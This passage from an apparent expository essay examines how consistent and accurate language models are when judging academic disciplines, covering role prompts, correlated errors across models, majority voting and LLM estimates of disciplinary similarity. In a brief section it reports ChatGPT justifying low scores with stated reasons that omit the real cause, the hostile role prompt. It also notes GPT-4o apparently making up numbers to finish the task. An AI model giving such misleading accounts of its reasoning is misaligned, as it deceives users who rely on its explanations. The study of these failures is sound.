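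In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), models compared long answers to the same question. The rate of circular preferences was 4.7 percent for GPT-4o, 12.2 percent for Llama 4 and 15.3 percent for Gemini 2.5. The test excludes some groups of three, so these rates aren't directly comparable with the coin-toss figure. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) cites earlier work that found circular preferences were more common among items of similar quality.

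*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested whether a single ranking with random errors could explain the circles in a model's answers, and rejected that explanation for every combination of model and dataset. A model may instead switch criteria, for example by judging how mathematical a field is from its theories in one comparison and from its statistics in the next. If so, naming the criterion in the question should remove some of the circles.

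### Contested topics

Moore and colleagues tested whether language models answer questions about values coherently. Their dataset has roughly 760 distinct questions on 180 topics, most of them in five wordings. Counting every paraphrase and translation separately gives about 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics. They compared a model's answers across paraphrases, across related questions on one topic, between multiple-choice and open-ended versions, and between English, Chinese, German and Japanese.

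Their measure of inconsistency is 0 if the model always gives the same probabilities to supporting and opposing something, and about 0.46 if it switches completely. The larger models were at least as consistent as the people who took the same tests. On related questions about one topic, people averaged 0.29 and Llama 3 averaged 0.19.

The models were less consistent on controversial topics. Llama 3's inconsistency score was about 0.4 on euthanasia, close to the maximum, and 0 on women's rights. It was more than twice as consistent on uncontroversial topics as on controversial ones, while for GPT-4o the difference was only 17 percent. Some of this inconsistency may be reasonable, since a person can object to euthanasia on moral grounds and still want it to be legal.

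Tuning seemed to make models less consistent. The tuned Llama 3 was about 60 percent more inconsistent across related questions than the untuned version. A model that splits its probability evenly on every question would get a perfect consistency score, so the untuned model's better score doesn't mean that it had firmer views.

These models are now old, and none of the questions was about an academic discipline. Stanford HAI's summary of the study, *Can AI Hold Consistent Values?* (2024), also names Claude among the consistent models, although Claude isn't on Moore and colleagues' list of tested models. Still, the results suggest that an evaluator should use the most rewordings on questions that scholars in the discipline disagree about.

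### Asking a model to play a role

Many users begin a prompt with "act as an expert in sociology". This changes the question's meaning, because sociologists disagree about what good sociology is, and the answer depends on which kind of sociologist the model imitates.

Thelwall, Schroeder and Dhanda (2026), in *Can ChatGPT be a good follower of academic paradigms?*, measured what happens when the prompt makes that choice. A paradigm is a set of shared beliefs about what counts as good research. They took 1,490 articles from eight pairs of competing paradigms in sociology, such as positivism, which looks for measurable regularities, and postmodernism, which denies that any neutral standpoint exists. ChatGPT scored the title and abstract of each article from 1 to 4 in five roles:

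- neutral
- a follower of the article's paradigm
- a follower of the article's paradigm who opposes the rival one
- a follower of the rival paradigm
- a follower of the rival paradigm who opposes the article's

GPT-4o mini scored each article five times in each role. As a follower of the article's own paradigm, it gave only slightly higher scores than in the neutral role. It gave lower scores as a follower of the rival paradigm, and the openly hostile role produced the lowest average for 14 of the 16 paradigms. Thelwall and colleagues call the penalty substantial in some cases, but show its size only in charts.

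The true penalty is probably larger than the measured one. ChatGPT chose the paradigms and wrote the searches that found the articles. In a check of 200 articles, only 66 percent belonged to the right paradigm. If the hostile role penalised only those articles, the true penalty would be about one and a half times the measured one. According to the paper, another 23.5 percent belonged to the rival paradigm and 12.5 percent to neither. The three shares add up to 102 percent, so at least one is wrong.

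A second study used 3,940 articles, better searches and milder prompts that described a belief without naming the paradigm. For seven of ten paradigms, articles received their lowest average score when ChatGPT played the role that valued their paradigm less. The drop was largest when ChatGPT played a positivist and scored interpretivist research, which studies how people make meaning in everyday life. The rival role did not lower the scores of Marxist and materialist feminist articles.

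A user who asks a model to answer as an expert from a particular school should therefore expect that school's judgment of its rivals. This is fine if the user wants to know what a positivist, for example, would think, but it is a mistake to present the answer as the discipline's view. To find out the discipline's view, it is better to leave out the role and ask how opinion is divided, or to ask in each rival role and report the range of answers.

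Giving the model other roles makes hardly any difference. *Whose Name Comes Up? III* (Sánchez-Guzmán, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026), an audit that Espín-Noboa co-wrote, asked 43 models to recommend scholars in six disciplines. The prompts, in English, Spanish or German, gave the model the role of a doctoral student looking for an adviser or a director looking for staff, in one of five countries. The audit ran each of the 2,160 prompts ten times on every model, making 928,800 requests in total.

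Role and language each explained about 0 percent of the variation in every measure. Country explained 22 percent of the variation in whether the scholars worked there and 31 percent of the variation in the lists' geographic diversity. But a model could reasonably take "You are a PhD student in Japan" as a request for scholars in Japan, so some of this effect comes from the model answering a different question. List length mattered more for accuracy. Asking for ten names instead of one lowered the share of real scholars who worked in the requested field by about 42 percentage points.

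The audit doesn't contradict Thelwall and colleagues, because a student and a director have no reason to disagree about who is a good physicist. It also estimates a single average effect of role across all 43 models, so opposite effects in different models could cancel out. Neither study tested a plain instruction to act as an expert. Sánchez-Guzmán and colleagues cite earlier research in which expert roles produced limited or inconsistent gains.

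### Reasons that leave out the cause

ChatGPT also wrote a short report to justify each score. Thelwall and colleagues found no report in which it justified a low score by saying that the article didn't fit the paradigm. In one report that gave a low score, ChatGPT asked for "deeper theoretical engagement" instead. Yet the articles and the scoring rules were the same in every role, so it was the hostile role that had lowered the average scores. Someone who read only the reports would have concluded that the articles had weak theory.

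If a model gives its answer first, the justification is a likely continuation of that answer. If the reasoning comes first, it can shape the answer but may still omit other influences, such as the order of the options. *Who Flips?* shows that a persuasive argument is weak evidence that an answer is correct. It had models argue for answers known to be wrong, and some of the arguments led other models to abandon correct answers.

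A user can try the same thing by asking for a justification of the opposite answer in a new conversation. If it is just as convincing, the first one added nothing. Reasons are still useful when they contain something to check, such as the name of a survey or a theorem. (A later section describes reasons that don't match the model's own votes.)

### Coherent answers that are wrong

Two contradictory answers can't both be right, so incoherence counts against an answer even without an answer key. But a model can be wrong in every wording, so coherence doesn't show that its answers are right.

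Jacomy and Borra (2024), in *Measuring LLM Self-consistency*, measured how consistently the models of 2023 answered a reworded question. They asked for the birth dates of 128 people with Wikipedia articles, from France, Japan, Ethiopia and Portland, Oregon. Five small optional changes to the prompt, such as replacing "date" with "day", gave 2⁵ = 32 wordings. They sent every wording to seven models in nine set-ups, with randomness at or near its minimum.

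Self-consistency here is the probability that two answers picked at random are the same. If 24 of 32 wordings give one date and the other 8 give another, self-consistency is (24/32)² + (8/32)², or 62.5 percent. GPT-4 had the highest average self-consistency, 70.5 percent.

According to Wikipedia, GPT-4's dates were right 54.4 percent of the time overall, and 90.8 percent of the time for people to whom it gave the same date in all 32 wordings. Self-consistency was a good filter for GPT-4, though partly because it selected famous people, whose dates are easier. The filter was useless for weaker models. Falcon 7B gave the same date every time for 20 people and was right about one of them, and FLAN-T5 did so for four people and was wrong about all of them.

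Asking the model whether it was sure didn't solve the problem. When Jacomy and Borra asked ChatGPT if it knew a little-known singer's birth date with certainty, it sometimes answered yes and gave a wrong date, sometimes answered no, and most often suggested that it didn't know but gave a date anyway.

The 32 wordings were also very similar, so passing the test is only weak evidence of coherence. Paraphrases that differed more might have exposed more of the errors.

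A model can even pass by saying almost nothing. *Coherence Under Commitment* (2026) examines a common measure of how far a model contradicts itself about whether some premises imply a conclusion. With p as the probability that they imply the conclusion and q as the probability that they imply its negation, the measure is

violation = the larger of 0 and p + q − 1

A model that gives 10 percent to each gets a perfect score, even if it responds this way to everything. The response can be right, since premises may leave both possibilities open. The paper therefore also records p + q, which shows how far the model committed to an answer. For a question about a discipline, the equivalent is to count how many of the coherent answers were "it depends".

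## Comparing the answers of different models

A model can give the same wrong answer in every run, however the question is worded, so careful users often ask a second and a third model. Agreement among the models is stronger evidence for the answer if they make their mistakes independently.

### What a unanimous answer is worth

Suppose three models each answer yes-or-no questions with 80 percent accuracy. If their errors are independent, all three are right on 0.8³ = 51.2 percent of the questions and all three are wrong on 0.2³ = 0.8 percent. They agree on 52 percent of the questions, and a unanimous answer is right 51.2 ÷ 52 = 98.5 percent of the time.

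Now suppose that all three share the same mistake on 10 percent of the questions and err independently on the rest. To keep its overall accuracy at 80 percent, each model must be right on 88.9 percent of the remaining questions. All three are then right on 0.9 × 0.889³ = 63.2 percent of all questions and wrong on 10.1 percent. They therefore agree on 73.3 percent of questions, and a unanimous answer is right 86 percent of the time (63.2 ÷ 73.3).

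| | Independent errors | Shared mistake on 10% of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of each model | 80% | 80% |
| Questions on which all three agree | 52% | 73% |
| Unanimous answers that are right | 98.5% | 86% |
| Two-to-one majorities that are right | 80% | 89% |
| Accuracy of the majority vote overall | 90% | 87% |

The models agree more often in the second case, but their agreement is weaker evidence. The two-to-one row looks odd because a split here rules out a shared mistake. Real errors don't divide so neatly into shared and separate ones, and split answers are usually less reliable than unanimous ones.

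As more models are added, the vote's accuracy would approach 100 percent in the first case but could never exceed 90 percent in the second. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) describes shared errors in the same way and states the general limit that no method of choosing among the models' answers can succeed on a question that every model got wrong.

### How closely models' errors are related

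Researchers usually measure shared error with a correlation, which is 0 if two models' errors are unrelated and 1 if they always miss the same questions. In the example above it is 0.44. A standard formula converts the average correlation ρ among n models into a number of independent ones:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

The three models in the example are worth about 1.6.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, applied this formula to GPT-5.6-Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies. Each model chose the better of two replies in 400 pairs with known labels. The models were right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made the three equivalent to about 1.4 independent models. By the same formula, even a thousand equally correlated models would be equivalent to fewer than two. Hossain and colleagues warn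 that these figures describe lost information and don't predict how accurate a vote will be.

The true correlation may be lower, because a wrong label makes every model that answers correctly look wrong. If 4 percent of the labels were wrong, three models with independent errors and a measured accuracy of 92 percent would show a correlation of about 0.43. Hossain and colleagues found that corrupting up to 10 percent of the labels barely changed the correlation among ten weaker models, but wrong labels have a much larger effect when models make few real errors.

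Other studies find strong correlations too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examines the answers of 71 older models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time, whereas random choices would match 33 percent of the time. The more accurate models shared more of their errors. On forecasting questions, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 among GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable in forecasting, because a surprising event makes everyone wrong in the same direction.

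Multiple-choice tests can hide shared failures. Among 130 multiple-choice questions in graduate-level science, Chen found none that all 52 models missed. When the models answered 79 of these questions without options, they all missed the same 10, according to a panel of five models that graded the answers. With options, at least one of many models will often be right by luck. Someone who asks for a discipline's leading theories gives the models no options, so a low rate of shared failure on a multiple-choice test is weak evidence that the models won't all fail on that question.

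### Why models make the same mistakes

Different models can make the same mistake partly because their training text overlaps. For example, several models repeated wrong solutions from the same exercise websites. Developers also tune their models in similar ways, which can reinforce the same habits. Some train their models on text that other companies' models wrote, which can pass on those models' mistakes.

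Outsiders can rarely tell which of these causes matters most. Hossain and colleagues applied one kind of tuning to three small models, and the correlation between the models' errors fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15. This kind of tuning alone probably doesn't explain the much higher correlation among the leading models.

Choosing models from different companies helps less than one might expect.

| Study | Correlation within a family or company | Correlation between them |
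|---|---|---|
| *Hidden Clones*, 17 models that read images | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Chen, 15 models on mixed questions | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen, the same models on harder questions | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Hossain and colleagues, six leading models | 0.40 | 0.42 |

*Hidden Clones* (2026) found the largest difference, but even there the 17 models together provided less evidence than three independent models would. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a checker from a different family shared as many errors with the model it was checking as a checker from the same family did.

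Models with different names can even be near-duplicates. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no announced connection between the two models.

### Similar scores, different answers

Models that share errors can still disagree on many questions. In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) compared models' answers on MMLU-Pro, a test of 12,032 questions from 14 disciplines. Models with similar scores disagreed on 16 to 66 percent of the questions. Among models that scored above 60 percent, the range was 16 to 38 percent. The answers came from older leaderboards, so current models may differ less.

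These rates are compatible with shared errors, even though they sound high. Two models that are each right 70 percent of the time and err independently would disagree on at least 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42 percent of the questions.

Yang and Wang showed how the choice of model can change a scientific result. In a trial with 5,494 schoolchildren, human graders had scored essays, and the original researchers had estimated that a literacy programme improved them by 0.44 on a standard scale. Yang and Wang had eight models score the essays instead and repeated the analysis. The new estimates ranged from 0.19 to 0.35, all below the original, so averaging them could not have reproduced the estimate based on human scores. The model whose scores best matched the graders' gave a rather low estimate.

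Their other case was a study of economic news on Russian state television. The original researchers had found that broadcasts were more likely to connect Russian officials with good news than with bad. Two of the eight models reversed this result. All the models ran at temperature zero, so the differences are unlikely to be due to chance.

A simulation shows how accurate labels can produce a bad estimate. The true effect was 1.0, and a labeller with 85 percent accuracy and purely random errors led to an estimate of 0.62. Two labellers with about 94 percent accuracy, whose errors fell mostly on one group of patients, led to estimates of 0.37 and 1.43. Similarly, if a model sorts a discipline's papers into schools of thought and recognises one school more easily than another, the count for each school will be wrong even if nearly all the labels are right.

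### Long answers with the same gaps

*Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compared four models with seven experts on 24 papers about whether a virus causes breast cancer. Three experts and all four models (GPT-5, GPT-5 Nano, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash) answered a long questionnaire about each paper.

On 75 questions that called for a written answer, the models' answers overlapped with one another significantly more than the experts' did. The models tended to list the same limitations and leave out the same ones, such as whether the sample was large enough, while the experts tended to raise different, complementary points. The models also commented less often than the experts on possible errors in a paper. GPT-5 scored the overlap, and it may have scored answers written in a style like its own too favorably. But the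 models' shared omissions were also apparent in a manual reading of the answers.

The models weren't worse than the experts in general. A model's answer overlapped with an expert's about as much as two experts' answers did, and the models sometimes noticed important points that the experts had missed. But a second model mostly repeated the first, while a second expert often added something new. A vote among the four models would therefore count their common points four times and could not restore a point that all of them had left out.

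The result of a vote can also depend on which models are included. The two Gemini models were much more lenient than the experts about whether a paper met the criteria for showing that a microbe causes cancer. They gave scores of 8 and 10 out of 10 to a study that only correlated mouse populations with breast cancer rates. The GPT-5 models were closer to the experts. A panel of two Gemini models and one GPT-5 model would therefore have given more lenient verdicts than a panel of one Gemini model and two GPT-5 models.

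### When a vote helps

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 90.5 percent right, and a majority vote of all 15 got 84.3 percent. Models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but the votes didn't show which one.

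Taking a vote among models may help someone who doesn't know which model is best, so Manrique and colleagues go too far in concluding that voting doesn't help because models fail on the same questions. The 15 models averaged about 75 percent, and the vote scored nearly ten points higher. The best model beat the vote, partly because many weaker models could outvote it.

Chen's results support this explanation. Across all 455 groups of three from a pool of 15 models, a group's vote was on average 10 points less accurate than its best member on hard questions and 2 points less accurate on easier ones. But when Chen combined only models of similar accuracy, the combination was about 2.7 points more accurate than repeated runs of the best model.

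*Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (Romanov, Bax and Niederer, 2026) makes the best case for using several models. The researchers had seven models check ten papers on lab-grown brain tissue against 23 reporting criteria, such as whether the authors had justified their sample size. Two scientists did the same, and the researchers scored the models on the 79 percent of items where the two agreed.

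| Method | Match with the scientists |
|---|---|
| Majority of five runs of one model | 89.2% |
| Majority of three different models | 92.1% |
| Majority of five different models | 93.3% |

The gain from five models is about four points, or seven or eight of roughly 182 items, and it applies only to items clear enough for both scientists to agree on. A gain of this kind makes sense because runs of one model share even more errors than different models do. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), which used rough numerical estimates, reports an error correlation of 0.91 between two runs of one model and 0.59 between different models. By the formula above, five runs would be worth about 1.1 independent answers and five models about 1.5.

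Errors were also more common when a model's runs disagreed. When all five runs agreed, the answer matched the scientists 93.2 percent of the time. This fell to 65.0 percent when the runs split four to one and 55.2 percent when they split three to two. Claude Opus 4.7 gave five identical answers on 87 percent of the items. At these rates, having a person check only the split items would miss roughly half of a model's wrong answers.

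In another part of the study, models extracted measurements from 18 papers on how calcium binds to a heart protein. Romanov and colleagues compared the results with a table that Niederer and others published in 2006. Where almost all the models' results differed from the table, the researchers checked the original papers and found several errors in the table, including a wrong conversion factor and a wrong temperature.

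Such a pattern doesn't always mean that the reference is wrong. Of the ten questions that were hardest for Manrique and colleagues' models, two depended on a document the models didn't have, and one depended on a court ruling issued after they were trained. Another had an answer option that read "thirty percent (10%)". In *BioEVAL* (2026), by Ye, Chandran Suja and colleagues, experts rechecked 40 bioengineering questions that were easiest or hardest for the models, and flagged 21 of them for revision or removal.

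### How to compare models

A good comparison uses the most accurate model available for the subject and two to four others of similar accuracy, preferably from different companies. If two of them nearly always make the same mistakes, only one is needed. Different-sounding answers are a poor reason to choose models. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) reports that among 38 models, pairs whose answers differed most in meaning shared about as many errors as pairs whose answers differed least. Adding a much weaker model for variety can raise or lower accuracy. When Hossain and colleagues combined leading models with weaker ones, the mixed group was more accurate than their three leading models on one dataset and less accurate on another.

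The next step is to test the group of models on questions with known answers, from the same discipline and of the same type as the real questions. Each model should answer in a new conversation, and people should supply the answer key. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a grader overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked shared mistakes as correct.

For two models that are wrong on shares a and b of the questions, and both wrong on a share c, the correlation is

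(c − a × b) ÷ √(a(1 − a) × b(1 − b))

Suppose that two models each miss 40 of 200 questions, and that 20 of the questions they miss are the same. If their errors were independent, they would both miss only about 8 questions. The correlation between their errors is (0.10 − 0.04) ÷ 0.16, or about 0.38. Accurate models make few errors, so this estimate can be imprecise even with many questions. Hossain and colleagues' figure of 0.56 has a 95 percent range of 0.42 to 0.68.

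If a question has more than two possible answers, it is better to count how often the models give the same wrong answer. Tieman and Markou ran each model five times and compared every run of one model with every run of the other. They subtracted the agreement expected by chance, since some wrong options are chosen by nearly every model.

It also helps to count how often the models' unanimous answers were right. Chen proves that groups with identical correlations between pairs can differ in how often all their members are wrong at once, so this rate has to be counted directly. If the group was unanimous on 150 test questions and wrong on 15 of them, readers can be about 90 percent confident in its unanimous answer to a similar question, however many models are in the group.

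When the models split on a real question, a reviewer should first check whether some of them described the evidence and others the opinions of experts. If not, the reviewer should look up whatever can be looked up, including any reference the models cite, and give the rest to someone who knows the field. For numerical estimates, such as similarity scores, the reviewer should report the range as well as the average. A person should also check a random sample of the unanimous answers. If nobody can settle a split, the reviewer should report it as "three of five models said yes", along with how often three-to-two majorities were right in the test.

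## A worked case: how similar are two disciplines?

Governments often want to encourage research that combines disciplines, so they need a way to measure it. An article that links two social sciences combines more similar fields than one that links a social science to physics. Researchers who want their measure to reflect this need a similarity score for every pair of fields, even though nobody can prove how similar two fields such as physics and geology are.

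Researchers normally calculate these scores from citations, which requires a large and expensive database. Cantone (2024), in *How To Correct The Classification Error By Asking To Large Language Models*, proposed asking language models for the scores instead. Cantone, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Estimation of disciplinary similarity with large language models*, then tried this with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They concluded that all three models did the task well enough and that Gemini's estimates were comparable to the traditional ones. They published their citation counts, so a reader can check part of that conclusion.

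### How researchers use the score

Similarity scores are an ingredient of the Rao-Stirling index, a common measure of how diverse an article's sources are. According to *Interdisciplinarity as Diversity in Citation Patterns among Journals* (2018), the name combines Rao, who published the original formula in 1982, and Stirling, who generalised it in 2007. The index is

sum of p_i × p_j × (1 − z_ij) over all pairs of fields i and j

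Here p_i is the share of the article's references that go to field i, and z_ij is the similarity of fields i and j. The sum counts each pair twice, once in each order. (Cantone and colleagues print the last factor as z − 1, which would make the index negative.) An article that cites only one field scores 0, and one that cites two fields equally scores 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × (1 − z), or (1 − z)/2.

Rafols and Meyer (2009) point out in *Diversity and network coherence as indicators of interdisciplinarity* that an advantage of including similarity in a diversity measure is that when a database adds a category closely resembling an existing one, articles that cite both hardly look more diverse. By one measure, the distance between nanoscience and general materials science is only 0.035, so an article that divides its references equally between them has a diversity score below 0.02. Rafols and Meyer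 also warn that the choice of distance is "inevitably value laden".

### What the models had to do

Cantone and colleagues used two lists of fields. The five-field list came from the Leiden Ranking of universities:

- biomedical and health sciences
- life and earth sciences
- mathematics and computer science
- physical sciences and engineering
- social sciences and humanities

They built the nine-field list from the 21 groups in Clarivate's Journal Citation Reports, a database of journals and the citations between them. They merged some groups and left out six, including all the humanities. The nine fields were biology, chemistry, clinical medicine, mathematics and computer science, economics and business, engineering and materials science, geology, physics, and psychology and social sciences.

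The prompt described the model as an expert in quantitative studies of science. The model's task was to write code in the programming language R that would produce a complete table of scores between 0 and 1, with three decimal places. It was to "approximate the real similarity values as closely as possible" and consider the nature of the research, the methods, the overlap in subject matter, the frequency of collaboration, and the similarity of publication venues and citation patterns.

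The prompt did not define "similar", and Cantone and colleagues distinguish two meanings. Two fields can be similar because they share features, such as methods and ideas, or because one can replace the other, as machine learning can sometimes replace traditional statistics. A model could reasonably have used either meaning, or switched between them from one pair to the next.

The prompt also told the model to think step by step but to output only R code. Models of that generation reasoned by writing out their steps, so the second instruction largely cancelled the first.

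Each model produced tables at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1. For the five-field list, each model did six runs at each temperature with the original names and six with each of five versions that changed one name, or 108 runs in total. For the nine-field list, each model did 33 runs at each temperature with the original names and 7 with five names changed at once, or 120 runs in total. That makes 228 tables per model and 684 across the three models. The abstract gives the total as 228, but its count of 16,200 estimates requires all 684 tables, since a five-field table has 10 pairs and a nine-field table has 36.

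Cantone and colleagues improved the prompt through repeated trials whose results they did not save. They also do not report how many replies were unusable, so a reader can't calculate bounds for missing answers. The number of tables equals the number planned, so either every reply was usable or the researchers replaced the ones that weren't.

### Similarity from citations

The comparison data were all the citations between journals in the nine fields in the 2023 edition of the database. For each field, the counts form a row of nine numbers that show how many citations its articles gave to each field. The most common way to compare two rows is the cosine:

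cosine = (sum of a_k × b_k) ÷ (√(sum of a_k²) × √(sum of b_k²))

Here a_k and b_k are the numbers of citations that the two fields made to field k. The cosine is 1 if both fields divide their citations in the same proportions, even if one field is much larger, and 0 if they cite no field in common.

The cosine between physics and geology is low, at 0.13, because each field cites itself far more than the other. Physicists give 68 percent of their citations to physics and 1 percent to geology, while geologists give 48 percent to geology and 2 percent to physics. Leaving out citations to these two fields raises the cosine to 0.65, because physicists and geologists cite the other seven fields in fairly similar proportions. Both numbers are correct, but the first measures similarity across all nine fields and the second only across the other seven.

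The similarity score also depends on the formula. Cantone and colleagues used seven formulas. They applied six of them to both the citations that fields gave and those they received, which produced 13 estimates per pair. The Tanimoto index uses raw counts, so it gives lower scores to fields of different sizes. The Hellinger formula takes the square root of each share, which gives more weight to small shares. For the citations that physics and geology gave, the Tanimoto score is 0.04 and the Hellinger score is 0.31.

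These choices can change the results of a study. Huang, Glänzel and colleagues, in *The comparison of various similarity measurement approaches on interdisciplinary indicators*, scored 37,627 articles from eight journals. The average Rao-Stirling index was 0.394 with cosine similarity and 0.716 with Ochiai's formula. When they ranked the articles by a related diversity measure, the correlation between the rankings from the two formulas was only 0.59. Whether they used citations given or citations received made little difference, with a correlation of 0.996 between those two rankings.

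A language model's score can therefore match one citation measure and be far from another, even when both measures use the same data.

### Consistent scores on different scales

At temperature zero, the three models gave very different averages for the nine fields. The table also shows the averages for two citation formulas, which anyone can calculate from the published counts of citations given. The last item it shows is the resulting Rao-Stirling index for an article that cites two fields equally.

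| Source of the scores | Average similarity of the 36 pairs | Index for an article citing two fields equally |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| Citations, cosine | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Citations, Hellinger | 0.34 | 0.33 |

A researcher using Gemini's average would call the article almost twice as diverse as a researcher using GPT-4o's would, even though both start from the same references.

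The choice of model can reverse the order of two articles on the index. Suppose one article divides its references equally between physics and the social sciences, and another equally among chemistry, engineering and geology. With the cosines from the citation data, the first scores 0.49 and the second 0.34. If every pair of fields had a similarity of 0.56, GPT-4o's average, the first would score 0.22 and the second 0.29. When all fields seem about equally similar, an article scores higher mostly by citing more of them.

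The scores varied much less between runs than between models. At temperature zero, the typical standard deviation for a pair in the nine-field list was 0.02 for Claude, 0.03 for Gemini and 0.07 for GPT-4o. Scores for pairs involving the social sciences varied more. Gemini's and GPT-4o's averages differ by 0.36, about five times GPT-4o's standard deviation, and extra runs would not close that gap.

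In the nine-field list, raising the temperature from 0 to 0.5 increased the standard deviation from 0.02 to 0.07 for Claude and from 0.03 to 0.07 for Gemini, although Cantone and colleagues say the estimates became only slightly less precise. Claude's average also rose, from 0.36 to 0.43. Most of their statistical tests found no significant change in spread, probably because the tests pooled all the pairs, so the large differences between pairs hid the smaller changes within each pair.

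Cantone and colleagues recommend Gemini mainly because its scores were consistently the closest to the citation measures. In the table, Gemini's average is the closest to the cosine average, but Claude's is closer to the Hellinger average. Even equal averages wouldn't show that the scores match pair by pair. The cosines range from 0.02 for physics and the social sciences to 0.61 for chemistry and engineering, and a model that answered 0.20 for every pair would match their average. Cantone and colleagues compare individual pairs in charts, but report neither an average error nor a correlation.

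That constant answer of 0.20 would differ from the cosine by about 0.12 on average. Claude's average error must be at least 0.16, the difference between the two averages, and GPT-4o's at least 0.36. By this standard, both models did worse than someone who gave the same number every time, though the comparison is slightly unfair because that person would need to know the right average in advance. GPT-4o's scores are also far too high by the Hellinger formula. Cantone and colleagues noticed that some of its scores were close to the middle of the scale, and took this as weak evidence that the model was making up numbers to complete the task.

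Claude and Gemini may still have ranked the 36 pairs of fields in the same order of similarity. If so, a researcher could convert one model's scale into the other's. A rank correlation would have shown whether the orders matched.

### Changing the names of the fields

A good estimate should change when the meaning of a field changes, but not when the field is only renamed. Cantone and colleagues tested the first requirement on the five-field list by removing part of a name. For example, when they shortened "social sciences and humanities" to "social sciences", its estimated similarity to the natural sciences rose, as it should, because the humanities are further from the natural sciences than economics or psychology is.

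The renaming of "physical sciences and engineering" is harder to interpret. Cantone and colleagues list the new name as "engineering" in their table of alternative names, but as "physics" in the text. Most of the field's similarities to other fields fell after the renaming, which they attribute to physics being more specialised than the combined field. That explanation doesn't apply if the prompt actually said "engineering".

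They tested the second requirement on the nine-field list using names they considered equivalent. The table shows the average size of the changes in both tests.

| Model | Substantive changes (five fields) | Supposedly trivial changes (nine fields) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.057 | 0.073 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.040 | 0.064 |
| GPT-4o | 0.066 | 0.064 |
| All three | 0.054 | 0.067 |

Supposedly trivial changes moved the scores slightly more than substantive ones. Chance can't explain much of the movement, because over so many runs it would change the scores by only about 0.01 on average. A change of 0.064 is nearly a third of Gemini's average score. The abstract says ChatGPT handled trivial changes best, but GPT-4o and Gemini are tied.

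The comparison is unfair to the models in two ways, though. In the five-field test only one name changed at a time, while in the nine-field test five changed at once, so both names in a pair could be new. And most of the changes weren't trivial:

- "Clinical medicine" became "health science", which can also cover nursing and public health.
- "Geology" became "earth science", which usually includes the oceans and the atmosphere.
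- "Psychology and social sciences" became "human sciences", which some readers would take to include history or philosophy.
- "Biology" became "life science", which is somewhat broader.
- "Mathematics and computer science" became "mathematics and informatics", the closest to a pure change of name.

Some of the new names fit the citation data better than the original ones. The group behind "geology" is called "geosciences" in the database, and "biology" included journals on agriculture and the environment. The models weren't told this, so their scores and the citation-based scores sometimes covered different fields.

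The renaming test shows that a user who types "earth science" instead of "geology" may get a noticeably different score, which a single table won't reveal. It doesn't prove that the models reacted to wording alone.

### Why a model might match the citation data

Cantone and colleagues offer two explanations for Gemini's match with the citation measures, and compare Gemini to a robot that reviews a restaurant. The robot may have developed its own sense of taste, in which case its agreement with human diners would suggest that there is something objective about taste. Or it may have no taste and only repeat the average opinion of the critics it has read.

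They favour the second explanation and suggest that Gemini may have learned published similarity scores through Google Scholar, though they have no direct evidence of what it read. If it did, Gemini would be convenient for a quick summary of past research, but its scores would not independently confirm the citation measures.

Mobini, Holst and colleagues (2026), in *Structurally Human, Semantically Biased*, had GPT-4o write reference lists from memory for 10,000 papers and compared the resulting citation networks with the real ones. The generated networks had a structure like that of the real ones, but their content was biased. So a model can reproduce some of the pattern of real citations without looking them up. This makes recall more plausible in Gemini's case, though GPT-4o's similarity scores were the furthest from the citation measures.

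The models' answers may have matched citation patterns simply because the prompt told the models to consider citation patterns. This makes the match weaker evidence that the models had found similarities between disciplines that exist independently of citations. The instruction can't explain why Gemini came closer than the other two models, because all three received it.

The models' own explanations don't help to decide. When Cantone and colleagues asked them to define disciplinary similarity, all three mentioned overlap or convergence between fields. Gemini's scores were the closest to the citation measures, but its definition listed shared concepts, shared methods and frequent borrowing or collaboration, not citations. These were general definitions, not records of how the models had chosen any particular number.

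### Combining models and citations

The method's main attraction is that it is quick and cheap. Cantone and colleagues needed special access to the citation database and about four hours of computing, while a language model produced a table in a few minutes and the whole experiment cost less than $15. They make three proposals for using such scores.

They first suggest that a single request to a model could eventually replace the citation calculation, but they say that this would require a precise and robust model and that none of the three qualified.

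They also suggest averaging several models and giving more weight to the more precise ones. They define precision as the inverse of the variance between runs, and the weights from the nine-field results would be about 66 percent for Claude, 29 percent for Gemini and 5 percent for GPT-4o. The combined average would be 0.32. Claude gets the most weight because it repeated itself most faithfully, although Gemini was closer to the citation measures. Weights based on each model's error on pairs with a reference answer would make more sense. (Models also tend to share errors, so even a well-weighted average may be less reliable than it looks.)

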